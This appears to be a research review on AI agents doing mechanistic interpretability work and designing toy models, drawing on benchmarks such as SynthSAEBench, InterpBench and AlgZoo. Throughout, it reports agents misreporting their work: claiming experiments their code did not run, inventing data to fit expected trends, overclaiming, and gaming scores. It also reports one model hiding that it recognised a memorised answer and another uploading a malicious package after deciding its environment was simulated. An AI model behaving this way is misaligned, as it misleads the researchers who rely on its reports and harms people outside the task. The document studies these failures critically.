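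By the next morning F1 had risen to 0.95, and within another day it reached 0.97. The average cosine similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The SAE has only a quarter as many latents as there are features, which limits how high this similarity can go. Even when Chanin trained directions for 4,096 latents using the features' true activations, the similarity reached only about 0.87.

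Several of the changes came from Chanin. His code had an option to start training with more active latents per input and gradually reduce their number, and Claude tried it. His code and instructions both suggested changing the Matryoshka SAE so that the smaller groups of latents learn from their own reconstruction and the full one, but not from those in between. Another change sorts the latents by how often they fire, so that the most frequent ones always belong to the smallest group.

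Claude found two ideas in the literature by itself. One came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, an older field that studies how to write signals as sums of a few elements from a large set. The paper's algorithm, LISTA, corrects its estimate over several steps, whereas an ordinary SAE computes its estimate in one. To see why this can help, suppose two latents have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6, each latent uses its own direction as its detecting weights, and only the first feature is present, with strength 1.

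1. The first guess is 1 for the correct latent and 0.6 for the other, because their directions overlap.
2. A reconstruction from both latents overshoots. Passing the error through the detecting weights gives corrections of −0.36 and −0.6.
3. Claude's version adds 0.3 times these corrections, so the activations become 0.89 and 0.42.

The wrong latent has lost 30% of its activation and the correct one only 11%, so the SAE can more easily leave the wrong one out. A single correction worked best. With more than three, the SAE reconstructed the data better but tracked the true features less well, as the Matching Pursuit SAE had done.

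Claude also found a loss that gives more weight to inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. The gain was minor, but the paper the loss came from had not suggested using it to improve SAEs in general.

Chanin had never heard of LISTA and was amazed by the idea, though he thought it would probably be obvious to an expert in both fields. One reader of his account replied that interpretability researchers had already been trying related algorithms in 2024. So the idea was less new than it seemed to Chanin, but a widely read agent can still save a specialist a lot of time.

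Two weeks earlier, another reader had given a group of Claude agents the same task, and they reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method. After encoding, it checks each active latent and switches it off if the reconstruction is almost as good without it. The F1 of 0.989 is higher than the probes' score, so 0.97 was not a ceiling.

### Bugs and noise

Claude interpreted its results less carefully than it produced them. In one round, a bug prevented the code from testing the new idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It found the mistake and repeated the experiment only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. It also kept building on the first things that worked, and Chanin had to push it towards different ideas. He compared the experience to working with a fast and very smart master's student who needs some guidance.

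A more fundamental objection is that Claude used the same benchmark to improve the SAE and to measure the improvement. Scores vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many ideas will keep some that scored well by chance. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 between random seeds, the best of 100 useless changes will on average look about 0.025 better than the original. The researcher who raised this objection had automated some work on probes in a similar way, and found that a large early improvement came from fitting randomness. In a comparable run by Andrej Karpathy on language model training, the last improvement came from changing the random seed.

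Chanin agreed that there was probably a lot of this in his own run, but said the method is still worthwhile if 90% of the results are noise and the rest are real insights, because the experiments are cheap. That is reasonable if someone then works out which results are real.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.88 to 0.97. A more plausible worry is that the changes suit only this dataset, which Chanin also suspects. He planned to test them on synthetic datasets with different properties.

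Chanin's attempts to confirm the gains on language models were inconclusive. The LISTA encoder seemed to break with the correction strength of 0.3 that had worked best on synthetic data, and with smaller values he could not distinguish its effect from noise. Testing one change properly could cost over $1,000. The tests also sometimes gave conflicting results, with Targeted Probe Perturbation going up while Spurious Correlation Removal went down. These are the two tests that did badly in his study of SAE benchmarks.

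He doesn't blame Claude for this, since he had asked it only to raise two numbers on SynthSAEBench. He also thinks the agent would have done worse if it had started with language models, because it benefited from clear numbers and quick experiments.

### Replicating published circuits

An agent that explains a network produces a description instead of a score, so somebody has to decide whether the description is right. One way to check is to give the agent a circuit that people have already explained. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), using six published analyses of language models. Each circuit had between 8 and 64 attention heads.

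The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components. It investigated one component at a time by looking at attention patterns, translating activations into the words they make more likely, and copying activations from one prompt to another. It could also write its own prompts. It used an average of 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and another language model compared the descriptions with the published ones.

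The agent did fairly well but no better than a single call to the same model with a fixed set of experimental results. This is surprising because some of the agent's experiments were sensible. For example, one circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To test whether a head in this circuit depended on people giving things, the agent wrote a sentence in which a company sends a proposal to a client. Such experiments did not raise the agent's score unless they changed its final description.

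The score itself was also questionable because Claude could describe the Mary and John circuit without seeing any experimental results. When Haklay and colleagues asked, it listed the heads and their published functions, though it had never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. It could also guess an algorithm close to the published one for at least one other circuit.

They tested how much Claude relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell considerably. The fall shows that Claude used the evidence. The steady accuracy before it is harder to interpret, because Claude could have been relying on memory or recognising the pattern despite the noise.

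Some of the published answers were doubtful too. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on ordinary text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so an agent that described it correctly could have lost marks.

As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They therefore test whether heads that an agent grouped together are easier to exchange than heads from different groups. On five circuits, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published ones scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The measure is useful for choosing between several runs, but it can't show whether the description of a group is correct.

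### Explaining 84 circuits with known answers

Researchers can avoid both memorised and doubtful answers by building the circuit themselves. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small transformers from the existing InterpBench collection. To make each one, InterpBench's creators compiled a short program into a network, then trained a second transformer to use the same circuit with more natural weights, which is why the networks are called semi-synthetic. The 84 circuits have 163 components in total.

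One of the networks takes a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. The agent gets the network, a list of its components and some example inputs and outputs. It has to describe each component, choose one of five labels for its role, and say what the whole network does.

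The agent, HyVE, first observes a component, then proposes a hypothesis and tests it by changing the component's activations. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to a limit of three hypotheses. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| Language model | Correct labels | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Networks described correctly | Code that ran without error |
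|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The labels are the easiest part. An agent that always chose "mapper" would be right 44% of the time, because 72 of the 163 components have that label. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best models scored below 0.6 on them. These scores are conservative, since two language models judged each description and the lower score counted.

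To find out where the agents went wrong, people examined 17 components in detail. The three strongest models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations, but their plans for testing those hypotheses were weaker. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71, Gemini's 1.41 and Claude's 1.24. In one weak plan, the agent hypothesized that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words, but its proposed experiment did not check whether earlier words mattered. Although GPT-5.4's plans scored highest, almost half of its code failed to run.

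An agent can also get the right answer without experimenting on the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described as many networks correctly as HyVE did with the same language model, but it tested its explanation by changing the network's activations in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the network, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. HyVE's results for whole networks also fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points when the researchers removed its testing stage.

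Good results on these small networks did not always carry over to a language model. In a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Claude described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often described a component as important because its activations pointed towards the answer, although removing the component made little difference. One circuit is too little evidence to rank the models in general, but the result shows that a ranking from toy networks can be reversed on a language model.

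### Searching for features in a language model

*SAEScientist-Bench*, published in September 2026, is further removed from toy models. Tan, He and colleagues gave ten agents an existing SAE for the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT and asked them to find the latent that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese or cats, among 131,072 candidates. The agents wrote short texts, saw which latents responded and submitted one latent. Each agent tried all 20 concepts three times.

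Three scores measured how strongly the latent responds to the concept compared with other latents, how well it separates texts about the concept from similar texts, and whether adding its direction to the model's activations makes the model write about the concept. People had chosen a reference latent for every concept.

| | Strength | Separation | Effect on writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
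| Reference latents | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |

The latents the agents chose separated texts almost as well as the reference latents did, but had only about half the effect on what the model wrote. This may be because the agents could measure activations during the search but could not test how a latent changed the model's writing. It is hard to know whether they would have chosen better with that ability.

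Some of the agents' experiments were good. Claude Opus 5 found a latent that responded strongly to sentences about cats, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The latent responded to these too, so Claude rejected it, concluding that it detected the letters "cat". But on Portuguese, the same agent designed the right comparison and misread the result, submitting a latent that responded more strongly to the English control sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81).

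The strength score needs careful interpretation because it falls sharply with small differences in rank. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese latent that separated the texts perfectly and affected the model's writing slightly more than the reference did, but the latent scored only 4 for strength. By Tan and colleagues' formula, its average rank was about 49 times that of the reference. If the reference ranked first, Sol's latent would still have been about 49th out of 131,072.

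### Checking the agents' reports

Reviewers need to check an agent's experiments as well as its conclusion, because the agent may not have run the experiments it describes. In his November 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan argued that agents could already run interpretability experiments and that reviewing their work had become the bottleneck. He gave examples of agents that claimed to have removed parts of a network when their code had not removed them. In another case, the supposed validation of a circuit only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had been given.

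His group at the University of Chicago built MechEvalAgent, an agent that reads a research report and runs the code. It checks whether the claims match the evidence, tries to reproduce the results, and then tests whether they hold for new data or another model. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents produced 20 of them, half by replicating existing work and half by answering open questions, and people wrote the other 10.

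Human reviewers using the same checklists found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others. It agreed with the reviewers on over 80% of judgements, but agreement dropped to about 45% when it could not run the code or could read only the report. The versions that couldn't run code also gave too many projects failing marks.

Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, and people's code had such problems too. Many were missing packages or mismatched array sizes, which need not affect the conclusion. In one of the more serious cases, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's, while every rerun gave 0.72, which was more favourable to the circuit. The agent had used only some of the examples, and a reader of the original report could not have known this.

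These figures are probably only a rough measure of MechEvalAgent's reliability. The three reviewers had helped write the study, and each project had only one reviewer. A project failed a check if it failed in any of three automated runs, which tends to increase the number of reported problems. Tan said that his group did not know how to evaluate an agent that evaluates others.

### AlgZoo: networks that nobody has fully explained

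The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, has a much stricter standard for an explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but has failed.

ARC defines explaining a network's performance as estimating its accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without testing it on sample inputs. A good estimate should be at least as close to the true accuracy as one from random testing with the same amount of computation. Under the stricter test for full understanding, the surprising facts that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained, measured in bits, should total no more than the optimisation that went into finding the weights.

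The networks that ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one by one and report the position of the second largest. With two numbers, this means finding the smaller one, and a network with two neurons and 10 parameters can do it. ARC wrote down a perfect version by hand:

1. After the first number x₀, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). The difference between them is x₀.
2. After the second number x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).
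3. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀. The score for the second position is the opposite, x₀ − x₁.

For the numbers 5 and 2, the scores are −3 and 3, so the network correctly picks the second position. The trained network does almost the same, but for some inputs its weights on x₀ and x₁ differ by about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have required tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise. The explanation relies on about 40 bits of surprising facts, and 22 of those bits are for the two near-equalities. ARC considers this total low enough to count as full understanding.

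ARC reached this result by checking every region of inputs in which the network behaves linearly. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, which handles lists of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work.

Neither approach was enough for the 432-parameter network, which has 16 neurons, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC identified the approximate roles of five neurons, which track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one of the recent inputs. This was enough to design a different network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the trained neurons did not match the design, and the approximation errors added up. ARC has set an open challenge to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random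 testing does.

Two readers took up the challenge and made some progress. One found a formula that explained about 99% of the variation in four neurons, using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The other found that the network encodes positions along a spiral. Interpretability papers often report findings like these, but in the accounts they posted, neither reader had used their finding to estimate the network's accuracy.

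Nobody appears to have published an AI agent's attempt at AlgZoo. The challenge has much of what helped Claude on SynthSAEBench, including fast experiments and a number to improve. The 432-parameter network also has no published solution that an agent could recall. Someone would have to check how the agent obtained its estimate, though, because the easiest way to match random testing is to run random tests and describe them as another method.

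### What people chose for the agents

The studies cover several skills, but in each of them people had already made many of the choices:

| Study | What people supplied | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench run | Dataset, measures, starting code and some ideas | Find and test improvements to the SAE |
| Haklay and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | Network, task examples and list of components | Test and describe each component |
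| SAEScientist-Bench | Language model, SAE and concept | Write test texts and choose a latent |
| MechEvalAgent | Finished research and a checklist | Rerun the work and look for failures |

SynthSAEBench shows how much the supplied toy model matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso decided that language models probably have hierarchies and correlations, and built both into the data, which made it possible for Claude to improve how an SAE handles them. Claude did not have to ask whether those assumptions were right, and its score would have been the same if they were wrong.

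Agents might also make flaws in a toy model's design harder to notice. For example, an agent told to reduce the loss of the compressed-computation model could have done so by exploiting the accidental mixing in the model's targets more thoroughly. To find the flaw, it would have had to question the baseline, as Bhagat and colleagues did.

MechEvalAgent comes closest to testing this kind of doubt, because it looks for mismatches between claims and experiments. But a report's conclusions about a toy model can be wrong even when the report matches its code. The open questions in that study also came from people, who asked the agents, for example, to find circuits related to sarcasm. Some systems give agents more freedom. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that chooses its own hypotheses within a topic.

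## Whether AI agents can design toy models: the evidence in 2026

A system that chooses its own hypotheses, as Mechanist does, has not yet designed a toy model. Someone still has to turn the hypothesis into data and a network to train, then decide whether the result means what it appears to mean. People did this for all the toy models described so far, and their work involved six steps:

1. *Noticing a puzzle.* Researchers found neurons that respond to several unrelated things and couldn't say why training produced them.
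2. *Guessing a cause.* They suspected that networks store more features than they have dimensions.
3. *Building the smallest network in which the cause can act.* Elhage and colleagues squeezed a list of invented numbers through a narrow layer and left out language and attention.
4. *Choosing a measure.* They counted the stored features and worked out what fraction of a dimension each one had.
5. *Rejecting the toy model if something else causes the effect.* Bhagat and colleagues did this when they traced the low loss of the compressed-computation model to its mixed targets.
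6. *Returning to large models.* Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers.

The order of these steps can vary. The compressed-computation model, for example, began as a way to test a decomposition method rather than to answer a puzzle about large models. But the steps require different kinds of judgement, and agents have shown much more ability at some than at others.

### Who designed the toy models of 2026

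In the research on agents discussed here, no agent designed a new toy model to explain something about neural networks. An example may exist elsewhere, but there is no sign of one in the recent work on computation in superposition. Gibson writes in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* that he devised the task himself after reading *The Softmax Bottleneck*, because he wanted to know how small networks learn to spread probability over just a few tokens. The only use of AI he mentions is that Claude prepared an animation. Bhagat and colleagues thank only people. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't say whether they used AI, but they got the idea of changing the loss from a comment by Lucius Bushnaq, one of the inventors of APD.

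These papers are weak evidence about what agents can do, because researchers now use AI assistants so routinely that they may not think to mention them. An assistant could have suggested part of a design in an unpublished conversation.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list several AI systems that write whole papers. The second version of Sakana's AI Scientist had three papers reviewed for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL, a large conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript. In that list, they don't describe either system as having introduced a toy model. They also point out that an acceptance is weak evidence that a system reliably does good research, since its developer can submit many papers and report only the successes.

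The rest of the evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from agents that did something similar to one of the steps, usually in a project with a different aim.

### Noticing a puzzle and guessing its cause

Mechanist provides the best evidence on whether AI agents can guess causes. Wang and colleagues gave it a graph of findings from 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a database of 43 million papers from 26 fields. After a person supplies a topic, one agent proposes hypotheses and another designs experiments, using a library of 32 methods. Other agents check the results and decide what to revise.

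One of its experiments, on subliminal learning, comes fairly close to a toy model. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In the original example, a teacher that liked owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Mechanist tested whether a trait could also pass through data that suggest a different preference. A teacher that preferred bananas generated pictures of fruit, and a filter removed every picture of a banana. About half of the remaining pictures showed apples. When asked for its favourite fruit, a student trained on these pictures drew a banana 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% before training and 2.1% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's pictures.

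This experiment has an invented trait, a control that removes the effect, a number to measure and a result that could have turned out differently. But people had already designed the teacher-student setup, and Mechanist changed only the data and the kind of model. The students were large pretrained models, so the experiment doesn't show how pictures of apples pass on a preference for bananas. A toy model could address that question. Designing one would mean looking for the smallest network in which filtered data still carry the trait, and Wang and colleagues don't describe Mechanist attempting this.

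Another case study began with an earlier finding that language models confuse facts with people's beliefs. For example, a model told that James believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles may give Los Angeles as the true location. Mechanist hypothesized that separate computations for facts and beliefs interfere with each other, and found attention heads consistent with this. In the language model Pythia-1B, switching off one head lowered accuracy on questions about what someone believes from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 0.71. Switching off three other heads had the opposite effect. The experiment supports the idea of separate computations, but it provides less evidence about why training produces them or why they interfere, which is the sort of question toy models are meant to answer.

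*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests whether an agent improves its explanations of SAE latents by revising them. The agent starts with one explanation, writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 that should not, then revises the explanation up to four times. A revised explanation ranked first for 83% of the latents with Claude 4 Sonnet and 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are weak evidence that revision helps, because up to four revised explanations compete with a single original. If there were four revisions and all five explanations were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time.

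Individual examples from the same study are more convincing. The original explanation of one latent mentioned knowledge and understanding of technology, but all four revisions correctly described the latent as responding to informal French.

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent more freedom. They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. For each paper, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research question, six days, $3,000 for calls to the language model and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed its work. The agent understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, although it couldn't have looked them up. So agents can make sensible guesses about someone else's research question.

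There is less evidence that AI agents notice good questions. In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes asking its agent to find interesting SAE latents in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The agent picked out a latent for a type of RNA that people had also chosen to include in their paper on Evo 2. But this latent was interesting because it matched known biology, so the test doesn't show that an agent would notice something like polysemantic neurons, which matched nothing researchers expected.

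### Building the network and choosing a measure

Agents can build almost anything a toy model requires once they have a plan. In both of Kirgis and colleagues' projects, the agent did all the engineering without human help, and that work was far more complex than building the networks in this report.

The harder part is deciding what to build. The agent tested its hypotheses on small datasets it had picked by hand or generated itself, then reported that the hypotheses were false. A toy model needs a small synthetic dataset, but a negative result on a badly chosen one means very little. In the network with two features and one dimension, for example, an agent that made both features always active would find no superposition and might conclude that networks don't use it. Elhage and colleagues avoided this mistake by varying how rarely the features were active, which they had reason to think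 mattered.

Goodfire has seen agents misuse synthetic data more blatantly. When a bug or failed download blocks an experiment, an agent may invent data that show the expected trend and plot those instead. The ground truth of these data is known only because the agent built the conclusion into them.

As for choosing a measure, the most successful agents didn't have to. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce faults in language models, such as deception or giving in to a user's false beliefs. Five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read each other's results and trained a small language model for about 30 minutes per attempt. For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement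 that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to help on every benchmark to score above zero. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.

The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults, and the best-scoring methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw. In another comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues caution that the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and that some of the agents' advantage is luck because their score is the best of about 150 attempts.

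They suggest that people could choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods. This makes sense for deception, where benchmarks exist, but in a new toy model the measure is often part of the discovery. For example, nobody could have asked an agent to maximise the number of features at D = 2/5 before Elhage and colleagues had defined D and seen that its values cluster.

### Rejecting a toy model and returning to large ones

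The authors who reviewed the agent's two papers scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and both recommended rejection without hesitation. Kirgis and colleagues traced much of the trouble to how the agent reacted to criticism. The agent had AI review its drafts dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. These reviews found many of the faults the authors later raised, and the agent usually responded by adding caveats to its findings. In both projects, it gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. It finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

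So the agent had the information it needed to reject its own work but didn't act on it. A second agent, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, worked on one of the questions and showed nearly all the same problems. The study was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. But it comes closest of these projects to testing what people did with the compressed-computation model.

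In that case, too, the designers had an early clue, because the model's solution seemed to depend less than expected on how rare the inputs were. They suspected that compressed computation might differ from computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues later found that the designers had tested each network only at the sparsity used to train it. On a wider range of inputs, the networks clearly fell into two groups. Those trained on rare inputs treated all 100 functions alike, while those trained on common inputs computed about half of the functions and added a constant to the other outputs, which was enough to beat the usual baseline without any superposition. A caveat about sparsity would have been accurate but would not have corrected the mistake, and new experiments designed to make the model fail were needed to show what was wrong.

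Agents may also be too quick to believe favorable results. Goodfire reports that they accept implausible results such as 100% accuracy and describe weak results as meaningful. Ferreira da Silva has said that Claude tends to overclaim when writing up research, so much that he often thinks it would have been easier to write the text himself. Chen and colleagues also detected outright cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. In one form of cheating, agents resubmitted the same method because random variation might give it a higher score.

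Returning to large models requires judgement as well as computing power, because the results are often ambiguous. Ferreira da Silva gives an example from his own work. He and Heimersheim developed a test that appears to distinguish feature directions in a language model from other directions, based on how the model responds when they push its activations along them. At Neel Nanda's suggestion, they applied the test to directions found by J-lens, a method from Anthropic, and these did not behave like features. J-lens seems to work well otherwise, so he became less confident in both J-lens and his own test. An agent biased towards optimism would probably have stayed confident in one of them.

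Agents can run this kind of check. Chen and colleagues' agents developed methods that still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those used in development, but people had made that check part of the study.

### Cheap experiments, but no score for insight

Toy models suit agents partly because most of the networks train in minutes, so an agent can try many ideas that fail. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid researchers. At that rate, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting graphics processors, while one researcher's idea could cost up to $1,200.

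This helps only if someone can tell good results from bad ones. Like Chenhao Tan, Goodfire finds that human checking is becoming the bottleneck. It adds that unchecked experiments do less harm than unchecked software, because other researchers can carry on without them. That holds as long as nobody builds on an experiment, but researchers had used the compressed-computation model to test APD before anyone found the model's flaw.

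Wide reading is a stronger advantage. In Goodfire's example, Evo 2 responds unusually to three short DNA sequences, TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine-learning specialist might see nothing special in them, but an agent immediately recognises them as the signals that tell a cell where a protein ends. Toy models have often relied on knowledge from other fields. The theory of superposition draws on compressed sensing, and Gibson recognised a Bloom filter in his network's weights. Claude made a similar connection in Chanin's SynthSAEBench run when it found the 2010 paper on LISTA, though it had a clear problem to solve and a number that showed the idea worked.

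No such number measures whether a toy model is informative, which I think is the most serious objection. An agent can lower a loss without learning anything. If someone told it to maximise the number of functions a network computes per neuron, it would probably find a loophole like the mixed targets long before it found a real mechanism. A program could check that the targets contain nothing unintended, that the effect appears with different random seeds, and that the supposed cause switches it on and off. These checks would have exposed the flaw in the compressed-computation model, but they can't establish whether a correct toy model is about anything that matters in a language model.

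Agents may also settle on an approach too early. Claude kept building on its first successes in Chanin's run, and Kirgis and colleagues saw something similar. Running several agents separately could help, since Goodfire finds that they typically take different approaches to an open question. Variety may not be necessary when agents have a score that shows when an approach is failing. Chen and colleagues' agents had one, and their scores kept rising even as the range of ideas they tried shrank slightly. Starting 30 runs from human ideas gave no better results than letting the agents choose. But an agent that has settled on the wrong cause for a puzzle can build a toy model that trains perfectly and shows a real effect with no connection to the puzzle.

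Recent language models have been trained on many accounts of toy models, so an agent asked for a new one may produce a variation on the 2022 superposition network. That would make it hard to credit the agent with originality, but the variation could still be useful, as some of those made by people have been. Henighan, Carter and colleagues learned something new by limiting the network's training data, and Olah and colleagues reused the network to study interference weights.

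### Setting one agent against another

A reader of Chanin's account suggested a way to get a score. After one Claude agent has improved an SAE on SynthSAEBench, a second could change the settings of the synthetic data, within reasonable limits, to find where the improved SAE fails and which improvements are robust. Nobody has reported trying this, but it would bring agents closer to design, because the second agent would have to devise experimental conditions.

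The limits would have to be chosen well, because an agent could defeat any SAE by giving two features the same direction, and researchers would learn nothing from that. One sensible rule would require linear probes to still detect the features almost perfectly. The information would then be available in the activations, and the agent's score could be the gap between the probes' F1 and the SAE's.

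The agent could then keep removing features from the data as long as the failure persisted. It might start with 16,384 features and end with two, one of which appears only when the other does. This is the example of "short" and words beginning with S, and it would explain absorption better than the full dataset does. Absorption is already known, so finding it again would only show that the procedure works. Finding a new failure would be more interesting.

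Even so, the agent would be searching among settings that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had written into their program. These settings include correlation and hierarchy but not, for example, the circles on which language models represent the days of the week. To discover that SAEs handle circles poorly, the agent would have to add a new kind of feature to the data, and it would need a reason to think that language models contain such features.

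### A proposed test

The following test is this report's own proposal. An agent receives the code for the original compressed-computation model, along with Bhagat and colleagues' explanation of why the model fails. It must build a small network that learns to compute more functions than it has neurons, and explain why the network does so. The agent has a week and enough computing power to train several thousand small networks, but no internet access.

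People have solved this problem, which gives the agent's work something to be compared with. It took them about a year, though not of continuous work: Bhagat and colleagues published their criticism on 23 June 2025, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim released the repaired model in July 2026. Judges would apply the five criteria for an informative toy model, with the repaired model as a reference:

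| Criterion | What the agent has to show | The repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Each target depends only on the inputs it is supposed to | The target is exactly ReLU(x) |
| Switch | One change stops the sharing of neurons, with all else equal | Squared error instead of the fourth power |
| Measure | A clear advantage over the best network that doesn't share neurons | About 26 times lower loss |
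| Could have failed | Ordinary training finds the solution from many random starts | Errors equally even in all 10 runs |
| Prediction | An effect to look for in language models, which may be absent | Only open questions, such as whether sharing survives in deeper networks |

The best network without sharing is not always the obvious one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared their model with a network that computes half of the functions and adds a constant to the other outputs. This network does about 7% better than one that ignores those outputs. The judges should also recalculate the advantage with squared error, since an agent might choose a loss that favors its network.

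They would have to decide in advance what counts as rigging. The fourth power of the error favours sharing, but this seems acceptable because the loss has no term for neurons and does not specify how the sharing happens. A term that directly rewards neurons for responding to several inputs would not be acceptable.

People should judge the designs, preferably without knowing which came from agents, because language models may trust each other's reasoning too much. Ferreira da Silva asked Claude Opus 4.8 to examine a transcript in which another Claude model, Mythos, uploaded a malicious software package after wrongly concluding that its internet was simulated. Opus accepted that reasoning and did not believe the event was real until it searched the web.

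#### Leakage

Using an agent whose training data end before July 2026 isn't a sufficient precaution. A comment under Bhagat and colleagues' post had already suggested a loss that "punishes outlier errors more", along with more discrete targets or a computation in several steps. An agent that had read the comment would only need to carry out the suggestion. Newgas also published a trained network for the AND task in July 2025, and Gibson's network appeared in 2026.

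Only training data from before 23 June 2025 would exclude all of this, and agents that old are weaker, so it would be best to test both old and new agents. If only the new ones succeed, the cause could be either better reasoning or having seen the comment. Asking them whether they remember the comment wouldn't show which, since Claude recognised a published circuit in Haklay and colleagues' study but didn't say so until asked.

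Some leakage is unavoidable. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network from 2022 uses a ReLU at the output to compute more functions than its neurons could handle separately. The rules should therefore forbid an output ReLU, or the agent could copy that network.

A better solution is to borrow Kirgis and colleagues' method and use a toy model that its designers have finished but not published. The agent would get the puzzle that led the designers to their model, and the designers would judge the agent's result. This would remove the leakage and could be repeated with every new toy model, but it depends on researchers being willing to delay publication or share their work early.

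#### Controls

Before training the model, the agent should write down why its design ought to work. Otherwise, it could try one exponent after another until the errors came out even. An agent that understood why the fourth power works would predict that an exponent of 2.5 works too. Chen and colleagues similarly required a short paper about each method, which the agent could not change after seeing the results.

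A program that picks the settings at random, using the same amount of computing, would show how much can be achieved without any understanding. Experienced researchers should also attempt the task, with the freedom to test and revise their ideas that those in Chen and colleagues' study lacked.

The most revealing control may be an impossible version of the task. Suppose the agent has to use squared error and clean targets, with exactly one active input at a time, 50 neurons, no biases and no ReLU at the output. By the argument about rank, no such network can do better than one that ignores half of the functions. The agent should say so and explain why. If it reports success instead, its reported success on the real task becomes less credible.

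#### What the results would mean

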